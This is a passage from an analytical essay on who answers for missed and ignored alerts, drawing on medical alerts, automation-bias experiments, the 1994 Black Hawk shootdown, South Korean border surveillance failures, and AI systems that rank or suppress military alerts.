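Absence could also explain much of it. Trainees worked in the clinics for only half a day to a day every two weeks, so an alert sent to a trainee and a primary-care clinician often had only one recipient at work. The second alert would then add little, even if neither recipient was relying on the other. It did sometimes help, since another clinician responded in 40 of the 74 cases where a trainee had ordered the test and the alert went unopened but somebody still followed up.

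#### Opening an alert and acting on it

After two weeks, 24 percent of the alerts sent to two clinicians were still unopened, compared with 12 percent of those sent to one. Follow-up was lacking for 7.3 percent of opened alerts and 9.7 percent of unopened ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some clinicians found the result in the patient's record without opening the alert, and others opened the alert and did nothing.

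An acknowledgement rate is therefore a poor measure of whether a unit acts on its alerts. A commander who sees that watchstanders opened 98 percent of the alerts may wrongly conclude that somebody dealt with them.

When a radiologist also told a clinician about the finding, by phone or in person, only 3 of 206 alerts lacked timely follow-up, compared with 84 of 745 alerts sent only electronically. Both figures exclude patients who were admitted to hospital soon afterwards. After adjustment, the odds of lacking timely follow-up were about 88 percent lower for alerts also communicated in speech (odds ratio 0.12).

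A phone call could speed up the response because the person who answers knows that the caller expects them to act. But the hospital required these calls only for life-threatening findings, which clinicians would probably have acted on faster anyway, so the study cannot separate the effect of the call from that of the emergency.

The result for double alerts has a similar weakness, because nobody assigned tests at random to one recipient or two. The second alert went out only when someone other than the patient's usual clinician had ordered the test, and those patients' care may be harder to coordinate for other reasons. The study therefore shows only an association, at one hospital system and over weeks rather than minutes. A fair test for armed forces would randomly assign each night's alerts to one watchstander or two and record how quickly someone acted.

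### Two people watching one automated aid

In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA ran randomized laboratory experiments with simulated cockpits. Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago reported the results to the agency's Ames Research Center. Her subjects were students, who steered a symbol on a screen while watching a map and four gauges. An automated aid signaled when to press a button. The experimenters told the students that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was sometimes wrong.

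Skitka's *Automation* describes the first experiment, in which 80 students worked alone, some with the aid and some without it. The aid gave no alert during six of the 100 events that required a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 among students who had to watch the gauges and map themselves. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them. The aid still helped overall, because its users responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and the other students to about 84.

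Afterwards, students who had used the aid rated how far it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility". Those who felt this more strongly tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44) and to follow more of the wrong instructions. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, with a machine in place of other people. The results don't show whether the feeling came before the mistakes, since students who had made many mistakes may have decided afterwards that the aid had been responsible for the job.

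The second experiment tested whether another person would catch what the first one missed. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the screen and had 75 multiplication problems to solve. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

Pairs and individuals did not differ significantly in either kind of error. Across all conditions, subjects missed an average of 1.9 of the six events the aid had failed to announce and followed 3.3 of its six wrong instructions. The multiplication problems could explain the lack of improvement as well as diffusion of responsibility can, since they took the co-pilot's attention away from monitoring. The same distraction would occur on many real watches, where the second person usually has other work. A second person may also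 have provided a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

The same experiment tested other remedies. An on-screen reminder to verify each instruction made no difference. Teaching students about the common errors people make with automated aids reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6, but did not help them notice events the aid had missed. Ordering them to verify every instruction, without the explanation, had no significant effect.

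Skitka also noted that professional pilots made the same kinds of error in a parallel study of two-person crews. Having a second pilot therefore did not eliminate the errors, but the study could not show whether it reduced them because no pilots were tested alone. She cited an earlier experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. Those working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

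A more recent study, *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), replaced the partner with a robot. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had people search circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a fairly reliable robot had already checked and marked. The robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups inspected nearly all of each board and rated their own effort as high. The people working after the robot had apparently looked in the right places but paid less attention. A supervisor who checks only that a watchstander is facing the screen would not notice this.

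### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone there to protect Kurdish refugees. The weather was clear. An AWACS, an aircraft with a large radar and a crew of controllers, was watching the area. Its crew knew that the helicopters were there, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), but the fighter pilots did not.

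The pilots twice told the AWACS crew about an unknown radar contact. The first time, a controller replied that he had no contact there. The second time, a controller confirmed the contact but didn't mention friendly helicopters. Each pilot then flew past once to look. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters, and both pilots fired.

Many people on the AWACS could have warned the pilots. The following account of their duties and actions draws on GAO and on *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* by Leveson, Allen and Storey.

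| Post | Main duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| En-route controller | Aircraft flying to and from the zone | Knew of the helicopters, but apparently thought they were near its border |
| Zone controller | Friendly aircraft inside the zone | Was unaware of the helicopters, because nobody had handed them over |
| Surveillance officer | Unknown aircraft | Queried a stray helicopter symbol on the senior director's screen |
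| Senior director | Supervising the controllers | Did not answer the query, which vanished after 60 seconds |
| Airborne command element | Enforcing the rules on opening fire | Expected the pilots to ask him for guidance, which they did not |
| Two experienced advisers | Helping a crew on its first day in the area | One was taking a break and the other a nap |

The query on the senior director's screen was also an alert. It had a recipient but no escalation, and after a minute there was no visible sign that anyone had asked.

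In his book on the shootdown, Scott Snook attributed the crew's inaction partly to diffuse responsibility. He argued that extra people are less of a safeguard than they seem, since each can count on the others to catch an error. The investigators' interviews seem to support him. The surveillance staff said they were responsible for aircraft south of the 36th parallel, the zone's southern edge, and the other controllers tracked and identified everything north of it. The other controllers said surveillance was responsible for unknown aircraft wherever they were. Air Force regulations required surveillance to track unknown aircraft throughout the zone.

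These statements may be unreliable because the crew made them under threat of court-martial, when each member had a strong reason to assign the job to somebody else. Leveson and colleagues concluded that the threat made it impossible to establish exactly what had gone wrong between the two groups, though people were clearly confused about who controlled what.

The cause may also have been different from that in the 1968 experiment, where every student knew about the seizure and some left it to others. Most of the AWACS crew seem to have lost track of the helicopters, whose radar returns had faded in the mountains. A zone controller who doesn't know a helicopter is there can't be leaving it to a colleague. Diffusion of responsibility best explains the silence of those who had some sign of the helicopters, including the surveillance officer, who sent one query and apparently did not pursue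 it.

Leveson and colleagues also disagree with Snook about why the en-route controller never handed the helicopters over to the zone controller. Snook blamed a broken computer terminal, which had forced the two to sit apart. Leveson and colleagues replied that controllers did not normally hand helicopters over even when they sat side by side. Helicopters usually stayed close to the border, so two handovers on each flight seemed a waste of effort. The shortcut worked until the helicopters flew deep into the zone. Snook calls this gradual departure from written rules "practical drift". If Leveson and colleagues are right, seating the controllers together would have changed little, because nobody had written a rule for helicopters.

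#### Two pilots checking one target

The same problem occurred on a smaller scale between the fighter pilots. A second pilot is supposed to provide an independent check before anyone fires. When the leader asked his wingman to confirm the identification, the wingman answered "tally two", which the leader took as agreement that the helicopters were Iraqi. The wingman later testified that he meant only that he could see two helicopters. He had not identified them, but he did not say so, and he fired at one when the leader told him to.

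Here, having a second person made the check weaker. A pilot who knew that he alone had made the identification might have flown past again, but this one believed his colleague agreed with him. The two checks were also far from independent, because everyone had told both men that no friendly helicopters would be in the area.

#### Who answered for it

The Air Force's accident board blamed a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters and ended with the two pilots. Commanders investigated 14 officers. A court-martial acquitted one of them, the senior director. Another received a letter of reprimand as non-judicial punishment, nine received administrative letters, and three faced no action. The Air Force's chief of staff later barred the two pilots from flying duties for three years and three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three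 years, according to GAO.

The senior director had argued at his trial that he was not responsible because his screen did not identify the helicopters as friendly. The acquittal does not show whether the court accepted this argument, but overlapping duties let every defendant blame someone else.

Diffusion of responsibility was at most one cause among many. An Air Combat Command official counted more than 130 mistakes. The AWACS crew had never worked together before that day and had completed only one of two required simulator sessions, with some members missing. None of the pilots' training photographs showed Black Hawks with external fuel tanks, which these two carried. Within 24 hours, however, the task force's commanders had addressed unclear duties by defining the AWACS crew's responsibilities more closely and adding helicopter flights to the daily schedule.

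### Alarms passed from one watch to the next

The same alarm can also reach people who are never on duty together. For example, an oil alarm on a ship may come on during one watch and still be unattended when the next watch takes over.

An alarm becomes easier to ignore each time one watch hands it over to the next. The first watch can leave it to the second, which has more time. The second finds the alarm already on and may reasonably assume the first checked it. By the fourth watch, three sets of people appear to have judged the alarm harmless, although possibly none of them checked it. The display can add to the problem. Under the IMO standard for ships' bridges, an acknowledged alarm shows only as a steady light, its least noticeable form, and that is what the next officer sees.

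When nobody acknowledges an order, the person who gave it cannot tell whether someone is carrying it out, everyone has left it to someone else, or nobody heard it. That person is in much the same position as a student on the intercom. The roll-call on an American missile-warning conference call removes part of the doubt, because the crew knows who has not answered.

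## False alarms and who answers for the alarm threshold

Naming one person to answer an alert does little good if that person has learned to expect a false alarm. The number of false alarms the guards hear depends largely on other people, who chose the equipment, set its threshold and decided how often to repair it.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

Suppose a border fence raises 20 false alarms a day, and one intruder a year crosses it and sets off a true alarm. The guards hear 20 × 365 = 7,300 false alarms a year and one true one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is 1 in 7,301, or about 0.014 percent.

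The rule for deciding whether to report an alert also applies to checking one. A check is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real, multiplied by the loss the check would prevent, outweighs the effort of checking. If each check takes two soldiers ten minutes, checking every alarm for a year takes about 2,400 hours of soldiers' time, a little more than one full-time job. The guards should check every alarm if stopping the intruder is worth more than that time. On a border with a hostile army it probably is, since one infiltrator could kill several people. If patrols find only half of the intruders, stopping one has to be worth twice as much, which is still likely.

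Guards learn the opposite from their own experience. A conscript who is on duty eight hours a day for 18 months hears about 3,650 false alarms. If intruders arrive at random, the conscript has about a 60 percent chance of never hearing a true alarm on duty. A guard who ignores every alarm is right 99.99 percent of the time and avoids thousands of walks in the cold. The reason to check is to prevent a loss that has not happened yet, and perhaps nobody has explained this to the guard.

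Some real fences have produced far more false alarms. Yang reports in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* that South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff found that, between February and June 2020, each company outpost on the land border averaged one false alarm every four and a half minutes, or 320 a day. A landing bird or a strong wind could set one off. If two soldiers spent ten minutes checking each alarm on foot, the checks would occupy more than four soldiers around the clock. Looking at a camera picture for 30 seconds per alarm would take less than three hours a day, so an outpost could check every alarm on a screen but not on foot. The Joint Chiefs did this analysis to justify buying a replacement system for 270 billion won, so they had a reason to make the old one look bad.

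### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many have proved false or unimportant. The best-known evidence is civilian. In 1995 the psychologists James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton reported an experiment in which students dealt with alarms of varying reliability while doing another task. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. Someone who had learned that half the alarms were real would answer about half of them. The other students answered all or none.

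Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms look alike, because if one alarm is worth checking, so is every other alarm with the same chance of being real. A guard at the hypothetical fence who matched perfectly would check about one alarm a year, with a 1 in 7,301 chance of that alarm being real. The alarms in the student experiment were far more likely to be real, so the experiment cannot show whether guards would check so few.

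Evidence from working air traffic controllers is more reassuring. In a 2009 study of 495 automated warnings that two aircraft might come too close, Christopher Wickens and colleagues found that 45 percent were false. Control centres with more false warnings also had more warnings that nobody acted on, but they found no sign that controllers there ignored true warnings or responded to them more slowly. The controllers were already watching the traffic and had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came. A guard who looks at the screen only when an alarm sounds does not have that independent knowledge.

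People also adjust to what their superiors punish. UNIST, a South Korean science university, describes Allied radar operators in the Second World War who mistook birds for bombers and set off air-raid alarms. After superiors scolded them, they began to mistake bombers for birds. UNIST gives no figures, but the story fits the standard theory of signal detection, in which each operator has a threshold for treating a blip as an enemy. Scolding operators for false alarms raises this threshold and scolding them for misses lowers it, but neither improves their ability to tell bombers from birds.

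Because the guard's threshold comes on top of the machine's, a more sensitive machine can catch fewer intruders. The figures below are invented.

| Machine's threshold | Intruders who set off an alarm | False alarms a day | Alarms the guard checks | Intruders caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 20 | 30% | 29% |
| High | 80% | 5 | 60% | 48% |

The low threshold would be better, at 95 percent against 80, if the unit had enough people to check every alarm and made sure they did. Whoever sets a threshold therefore needs to know how many guards will be on duty and how they respond to alarms.

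### Ten appearances at Goseong

The man who swam to South Korea on 16 February 2021 came ashore near Goseong, in the country's north-east. He appeared on military cameras ten times before and during his discovery, and soldiers missed the first eight. These counts come from Yang and from Daum's *Cameras caught visitor from North, soldiers took longer*.

| Time | Cameras | Appearances | Alarms | Did soldiers notice? |
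|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:05–1:38 a.m. | Army coastal cameras | 5 | 2 | No |
| 4:12–4:14 a.m. | Fence cameras run by the Navy | 3 | 0 | No |
| 4:16–4:18 a.m. | Checkpoint cameras | 2 | Not reported | Yes |

Only two alarms sounded during the eight missed appearances, so dismissing alarms can directly explain only part of the failure. During the other appearances, the soldiers would have had to spot a man on a screen without an alarm to prompt them.

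Accounts differ on why no one acted on the two alarms. In the official account given in the first section, one soldier took an alarm for a computer error and another missed one because of a phone call. But Yang writes in *Can the Military Remodel the 22nd Division?* that the soldier watching the video judged both to be false alarms with natural causes. A long run of false alarms would encourage soldiers to assume a computer error or a natural cause, but the soldier on the phone made no judgment about the alarm because he or she didn't notice it.

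The weather made a natural cause more believable. *A Study on Institutional Improvement Measures for Next-Generation Coastal Surveillance Operations* (이, 2025) reports a strong westerly wind of 10 to 13 metres per second that night. Yang (2021) reported that inspectors who later visited the 22nd Division, which guards this coast, found that its ageing surveillance system often gave false alarms. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for the Goseong cameras, and the figure of one every four and a half minutes comes from outposts on the land border. Alarm fatigue therefore probably affected the soldier who dismissed an alarm, but this is not certain.

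Changing the threshold could not have solved the division's problem. Lowering it might have produced alarms for more of the swimmer's appearances, but also more false alarms from a system that already gave too many. With a higher threshold, the control room would have had fewer alarms to deal with, but might have lost the two that did sound. Only better sensors, or more people with time to look, could have reduced both missed detections and false alarms.

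### Four candidates for blame

The soldiers in the control room were the easiest to blame, because the recordings showed what they had missed and when. The Joint Chiefs said that the guards had not followed the proper procedures, according to The Korea Times. The criticism is fair, because checking the camera picture would have taken seconds, and the procedure exists so that a tired guard doesn't have to judge how likely an alarm is to be real. But someone else had arranged the work so that soldiers had to adjust a computer or answer the phone during a watch, which kept them from giving the screens their full attention.

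A second group had bought and accepted equipment known to be weak. *An Exploratory Study on the Success Factors of the GOP Scientific Guard* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports that evaluators twice judged versions of the land-border system unfit for combat before the army installed it in 2015 and 2016. According to Yang, the military substantially relaxed its performance requirements after suppliers failed the tests, because commanders counted installing the system as an achievement. The system also watches a strip 30 to 50 metres wide, whereas civilian airports set a detection range of a few metres. A wider strip gives more warning but takes in more birds and branches.

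The buyers could argue that an imperfect fence sensor is better than none. Kim and colleagues describe a 2020 survey in which commanders and staff officers rated the system as effective, especially at saving manpower, but they criticise the survey for leaving its terms undefined. A system that saves manpower may still give too many false alarms. Accepting a weak system is defensible if those who accept it also provide enough guards to deal with its errors, but the defence ministry promoted this one as able to hold the front line with fewer troops.

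A third possible culprit is whoever let faults persist. Between September 2015 and August 2020, the land-border system had 2,749 malfunctions and errors, about 1.5 a day. Asia Economy's *GOP and Coastal Border Security Systems Were Both Inadequate* reports that when a man jumped the fence in November 2020 without setting off the alarm, nobody had inspected the system since its installation. Earlier that year, two civilians cut the fence at Jeju naval base and walked in. Choi's *Jeju Naval Base Fence Cut Alarm Malfunction* reports that no alarm sounded because the system's motion detection was off, and that the response team, which was supposed to be ready in five minutes, took two hours. Turning off motion detection has the same effect as setting an infinitely high threshold, and the guard on duty may not know it is off.

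People in this position are harder to excuse than the buyers. A buyer choosing a system in 2006 could not know exactly how it would perform on a windy night fifteen years later, but a unit that hears hundreds of false alarms a day can count them. Commanders who received such a count, or could have asked for one, had the knowledge that Matthias thought the users of machines lacked. They may not have had the money to replace the equipment, in which case their duty was to report the problem to someone who did.

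Finally, the planners who cut the staff may also be accountable. The 22nd Division guarded 100 kilometres, 30 on land and 70 along the coast, while other front-line divisions guarded 25 to 40. It had nevertheless lost about 1,000 personnel and, unlike its neighbours, had no brigade in reserve. *차세대 해안경계시스템에 관한 연구* (이, 신 and 차, 2022), a study of South Korean coastal surveillance, reports that two guards were watching 70 monitors at Jeju when the intruders came in. It cites research suggesting that one person can keep track of about 16 cameras. The planners could answer that South Korea has fewer and fewer young men to conscript and that every division would like more people. That explains why they made cuts, but not why they cut a division with an unusually long line to guard.

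#### What the penalties covered

The defence ministry took action against 24 people over the swimmer. Yang (2021), in *Why Has the Disciplinary Severity for 'Swimming Defection' Changed*, lists the measures:

- The ministry dismissed the division commander, citing poor coastal operations and neglect in supervising sluice gates and drains. The swimmer had crawled under the fence through a drain that the division did not know existed.
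- It sent the brigade commander, the present and former battalion commanders and the head of a joint operations support centre to a disciplinary committee, on the same grounds.
- It left 18 others, reportedly including one enlisted soldier, to the Ground Operations Command.
- The corps commander received a severe written warning.

These penalties reached beyond the people closest to the incident. The heaviest one that Yang reports fell on a general who was not in the control room, and apparently only one enlisted soldier was penalized. The ministry examined people higher up the chain of command, but it appears not to have examined those who had earlier relaxed the requirements or those who decided on staffing. The published grounds concerned the response that night, coastal operations and the drains, but not the false-alarm rate or the loss of 1,000 personnel.

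The ministry's remedies addressed those omitted causes. It decided to upgrade the division's surveillance system with software meant to reduce false alarms, and planned to expand the division's reserve battalion from about 40 people to about 500. These measures suggest that officials thought the equipment and staffing had contributed to the failure, even though nobody is known to have answered for either. A remedy does not prove that an earlier decision was negligent, since officials may learn only afterwards that a risk was serious. But the ministry itself said the equipment had deteriorated with age, which is gradual and easy to foresee.

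#### Whether the sensors did their job

이 and colleagues take a more favourable view of the equipment, concluding that its performance was not the problem in the four coastal failures that the South Korean press reported between 2019 and 2021. In all four, a sensor picked up the boat or swimmer, but the person on watch did not recognise it. They also point out that in four successful operations over a similar period, the army, navy and coast guard caught the suspicious vessel once someone had recognised or reported it.

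A sensor can detect a target without helping anyone recognise it. In May 2020, eight people from China landed secretly at Taean, on the west coast. Radar, cameras and thermal imagers picked up their boat 13 times, but according to 이, the people who looked at the images took it for a pleasure boat and its passengers for anglers. Hundreds or thousands of boats pass through some areas each day, so even when radar detects them all, a guard still has to work out which one matters. 이 argues that such failures come from how the army organises surveillance, not merely from poor discipline. This is more convincing than the conclusion that the equipment was adequate.

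### An alarm that soldiers answered

Soldiers did respond to the alarm on 1 January 2022, when a man heading north climbed the border fence. They found no damage, the control room replayed the wrong minutes of video, and its chief closed the matter.

The soldiers went to look despite alarm fatigue, and their search made them more confident that the alarm was false. That was a reasonable inference for people used to false alarms. If only one alarm in thousands is real and a patrol finds no trace of an intruder, there was almost certainly no intruder.

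The unit did have reason to think this alarm was different. Daum's *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times* reports that at 12:51 p.m. a camera showed the man near the Civilian Control Line, which limits civilian access to the border area. Soldiers broadcast a warning to him but took no further action. He crossed the fence at 6:36 p.m. An alarm that follows such a sighting is far more likely to be real than one after an ordinary windy afternoon. If the people assessing the alarm had connected it to the sighting, the undamaged fence would have reassured them much less.

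The Joint Chiefs gave other reasons for missing him. Three cameras recorded him five times, but the pictures were blurry, and he crossed behind a guard post that blocked the view. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs apologised to lawmakers (Associated Press, 2022).

Aju Daily reported a more damaging account that a soldier had posted on Facebook. He claimed that the alarm had sounded for 40 seconds, that a comrade had reported what was probably a person, and that a superior had passed it off as a malfunction. Nobody appears to have confirmed this. If it is true, the superior could blame a malfunction only because malfunctions were so common.

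### The drone over Tel Aviv

Whether an alarm sounded for the drone that hit Tel Aviv on 19 July 2024 depended on the judgment of an operator, who classed it as no threat. The Israeli military's published account consists mainly of statements and initial findings from the day of the attack. The military's spokesman said no alert had gone off and an examination was under way (IDF, 2024).

The initial findings nevertheless confirm that the air force had tracked the drone for at least six minutes, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF yet to explain why extended-range drone wasn't engaged* (2024). No sirens sounded because nobody acted against the drone as a target. The Jerusalem Post adds that tracking was not continuous, because radars in different sectors cover different parts of the sky. The operator may therefore have seen only part of the drone's path, which would make the mistake easier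 to forgive.

The military attributed the failure to human error. The air force accepted full responsibility as the service that defends Israel's skies, according to Ynetnews' *'Bad incident'*. Such a statement spares the operator some public blame, but it doesn't identify who decided that a city would get no siren until someone had classified an object as hostile. Because of that decision, one operator's judgment controlled both the weapons and the warning, although a siren can be justified on much weaker evidence than an interception.

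A later drone strike shows that the air force could have made a different choice. A Houthi drone hit a residential building in Yavne, in central Israel, after the air force had treated it as suspicious but held fire in case it was a civilian aircraft. According to i24NEWS, the air force commander's inquiry concluded that warnings should be extensive even when nobody has clearly classed an aircraft as hostile. The air force can thus keep a high threshold for shooting and use a lower one for sirens. The lower threshold means more false alarms, and residents should not bear all the blame if they begin to ignore the sirens.

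### Who should own a threshold

In each of these cases an investigator could in principle name the person who dismissed an alarm or misread an object. It is harder to identify who is responsible for the threshold, because several people and offices influence its effects. A procurement office writes the performance requirement, a technician adjusts the sensor, a commander decides how many people watch it, and a budget office decides when to replace it. Any of them can make the false-alarm problem worse while following their own rules.

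According to 이 and colleagues, intelligence staff in South Korea's coastal army units are responsible for surveillance equipment at brigade level and above. In battalions and smaller units, the infantry officers who run the outposts must operate the equipment, maintain it and train their soldiers to use it, though they get little training on it themselves. 이 and colleagues propose separate surveillance teams under the intelligence staff. These teams would have both the expertise and the responsibility, but no say over how many soldiers a battalion has.

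Whoever owns an alarm threshold needs the authority to change it and enough influence over staffing to make sure that people can check the alarms it produces. A battalion commander knows the local birds, weather and duty roster, while a higher headquarters has a better idea of how much harm an intruder could do and can move troops. The headquarters should therefore state how many misses and false alarms it will accept, and a named officer in the battalion should keep the system within those limits or report that it cannot be done. If the headquarters receives such a report and changes neither the limits nor the staffing, it should answer for the result. The guard remains accountable for checking alarms, provided there are not too many for a guard to check.

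False alarms are easier to count than misses, because a unit hears every false alarm but learns of a miss only if the intruder is later caught or admits to having crossed. A threshold's owner who hears complaints only about false alarms will be tempted to raise it. To measure the miss rate, a unit has to send its own soldiers over the fence and see how often the alarm sounds. Yang mentions calls to repeat performance tests in different seasons, which would help because wind, snow and leaves change what a sensor picks up.

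Some false alarms have nothing to do with a threshold. The false North American missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, for example, came from errors inside the warning system, so the people responsible for its software and parts would have been better placed to prevent them than anyone adjusting a sensor. But guards may learn to distrust alarms whether the false ones come from a broken circuit or a gull, so someone should count both kinds.

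South Korea finished installing new thermal cameras in December 2024. According to Janes, the country's arms procurement agency says the cameras have reduced weaknesses caused by false alarms and ageing equipment, but has declined to give Janes more information about them. A lower false-alarm rate could mean that the cameras distinguish people from birds better, or that someone raised the alarm threshold and the cameras now miss more people. Telling which would require comparing the rate of misses before and after the change.

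## Alerts that AI systems generate, rank or suppress

The threshold on a fence sensor is a number that an officer can read, change and answer for. Many newer systems instead use a learned model, which is software trained on past examples rather than given hand-written rules. The model scores each signal, and the score determines whether a person sees the signal and how high it ranks in a list.

Armed forces already use such software to find targets. With the Maven Smart System, which applies computer vision to battlefield data, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment*. Software that filters warnings saves labour in the same way, but it leaves fewer people to check the raw signals for anything it left out.

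### Hidden alerts and silent updates

Suppose a base radar picks up 200 objects a night and a model hides 180 of them because it classifies them as birds. If one of the 180 is a drone, the watchstander never saw it and so did not ignore it. As with NORAD's velocity gates, investigators have to turn to whoever approved the filter. They can do that only if the system kept a record of what it hid, because otherwise they can't distinguish a hidden contact from one the radar never detected.

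Older systems also hide radar tracks from operators. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system, has a function called Drop-Track that removes tracks from the display if they meet preset criteria for clutter, such as bad weather (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). An officer can read those criteria and object to them. A learned model has no readable criteria, so an officer can approve only its measured results, such as hiding 90 percent of birds and 2 percent of drones in trials. The argument about a responsibility gap starts from this lack of readable criteria.

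That approval holds only for the version of the model tested in the trials. In a hypothetical case, a commander sets the base alarm to sound for any score above 0.70, and the supplier then retrains the model on a season of bird recordings. The approval does not cover the retrained model.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm setting | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Drones that set off the alarm | 95% | 85% |
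| False alarms a night | 20 | 5 |

With the new version, the unit misses three times as many drones at the same setting. The crew will notice only that there are fewer alerts at night, which looks like an improvement. The commander might have accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms, but nobody asked. Before installing the new version, the unit could run the same recorded drone flights through both versions and let the commander choose a new setting from the results.

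### A true alert that nobody reaches

An alert can go unread because software ranks it too low, even though it stays visible in the queue. For example, an analyst who monitors an air base's computer network might start an eight-hour shift with 300 alerts waiting. Each takes four minutes to check, so the analyst can get through 120. The software sorts all 300 by anomaly score, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far a reading departs from normal.

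The one real alert comes from an intruder copying data from the server that feeds the air-defence radar, slowly enough that the alert scores only 0.41. Another 180 alerts score higher, many of them from printers and routine software updates, so the real one is 181st on the list. The shift ends with only the first 120 alerts reviewed.

If unread alerts stay in the queue, the next shift won't reach the true alert either. Each shift, 180 higher-scoring alerts arrive and the analyst reads 120, so the true alert drops 60 places, from 181st to 241st and then to 301st. The analyst will reach it only by reading more alerts per shift than arrive above it.

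The analyst can review only the 40 percent of alerts with the highest scores, so the lowest score in that group is in effect a threshold. If the number of alerts doubles, the analyst can review only the top 20 percent. No commander chose either figure, and nobody ordered the analyst to neglect the air-defence server.

An analyst who can read only 120 of 300 alerts a night needs some way to choose them. Random selection would catch 40 percent of true alerts on average, so a ranking that puts 90 percent of them in the top 120 is far better. But the ranking tends to miss the same kind of alert every night, and an intruder who learns which kind can exploit this.

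The Cove article on alert displays proposes ranking alerts by both the strength of the signal and how much the mission depends on the affected system. In the example, the base could give each system a whole-number weight from 1 to 10 and multiply it by the anomaly score. The air-defence server has a weight of 10, so its alert now scores 4.1. An alert from a system with a weight of 4 or less can score at most 4 × 1 = 4, so it always ranks below the server's alert. If 30 of the 300 alerts come from systems with a weight of 5 or more, the true alert ranks 30th or higher, and the analyst reads it within two hours.

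Weights can also be wrong, and they go out of date. A sensor that hardly matters while a ship is in transit may be vital in the last moments of an engagement. The article therefore argues that the operators and engineers who know the platform should set the weights, that the reason for each weight should appear with the alert, and that the operator should be able to override the weight. This would also help an inquiry, because investigators could ask whoever set a weight to explain it. The article gives no data, so it does not establish how many more true alerts such a ranking would catch.

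### Fewer alerts for a busy operator

A submarine crew may have even less time to read alerts. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose software that would show the watchstander fewer alerts when the boat is busy. They imagine a fire control technician who runs the combat systems and also watches a cybersecurity display for nearly a thousand devices. The display can list a rootkit (software that hides an intruder) alongside a notice about outdated printer firmware. Some faults must be repaired at a shore depot, and some alerts never clear.

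The software would estimate the technician's workload from data the submarine already records. A torpedo in the water, more than 15 nearby contacts, or three manoeuvres within an hour would each count as high workload. It would estimate cyber exposure separately, from the boat's connections to the outside. High workload would raise the threshold for low-value alerts, and high exposure would lower it. For each alert, the software would then choose one of four actions:

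- deal with it automatically and log it
- show the technician the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning
- show the technician all of the reasoning
- send it to specialists ashore, if communications allow

Conklin and colleagues propose all of this without having run an experiment. They call their central claim, that such data can predict when people review alerts badly, a hypothesis "rather than a result". Their workload rules still need calibration. Their figures for an average security team, 4,484 alerts a day with 67 percent beyond its capacity, come from a 2023 report by Vectra AI, a security vendor.

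Allowing for the reviewer's workload makes sense, because a technician cannot study printer warnings while the boat is evading a torpedo. But the exposure estimate depends on current outside connections. If an intruder planted malicious software in port and it became active at depth, the estimate would be low and the threshold could be high when the crew could not call for help. The alerting software would then have to recognise the alert as high-value on its own.

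An attacker might also be able to raise the workload estimate. Conklin and colleagues leave out some signals partly for this reason, but they list the volume of alerts among the inputs. A flood of trivial alerts could therefore cause the software to hide more of them.

The proposal includes two safeguards. The system would keep every alert it handled automatically, so that a reviewer could later examine the decision to hide it, and it would periodically make the operator review a sample. The air base example shows roughly what sampling can achieve. Suppose the analyst reads the top 100 alerts and 20 chosen at random from the other 200. An alert in 181st place then has a 10 percent chance of being read. If the intruder sets off one such alert in every shift, and each shift starts with a fresh queue, the chance of catching at least one within seven shifts is

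1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52.

That is slow, and the analyst loses 20 places near the top of the list. But without the sample, the chance would be zero, and the commander would have no estimate of what the ranking was missing.

### West Point cadets and the general public

When software does show an alert, its label or position acts as advice, which the watchstander may follow too readily. Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course to take a survey, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey of the public in nine countries.

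Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly obscured picture. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and the participant could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the suggestion was right.

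The study measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Kept their answer when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, a statistically significant difference. These are percentages of all rounds, but the AI was wrong in only about half of them. A separate analysis covered the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. Its predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

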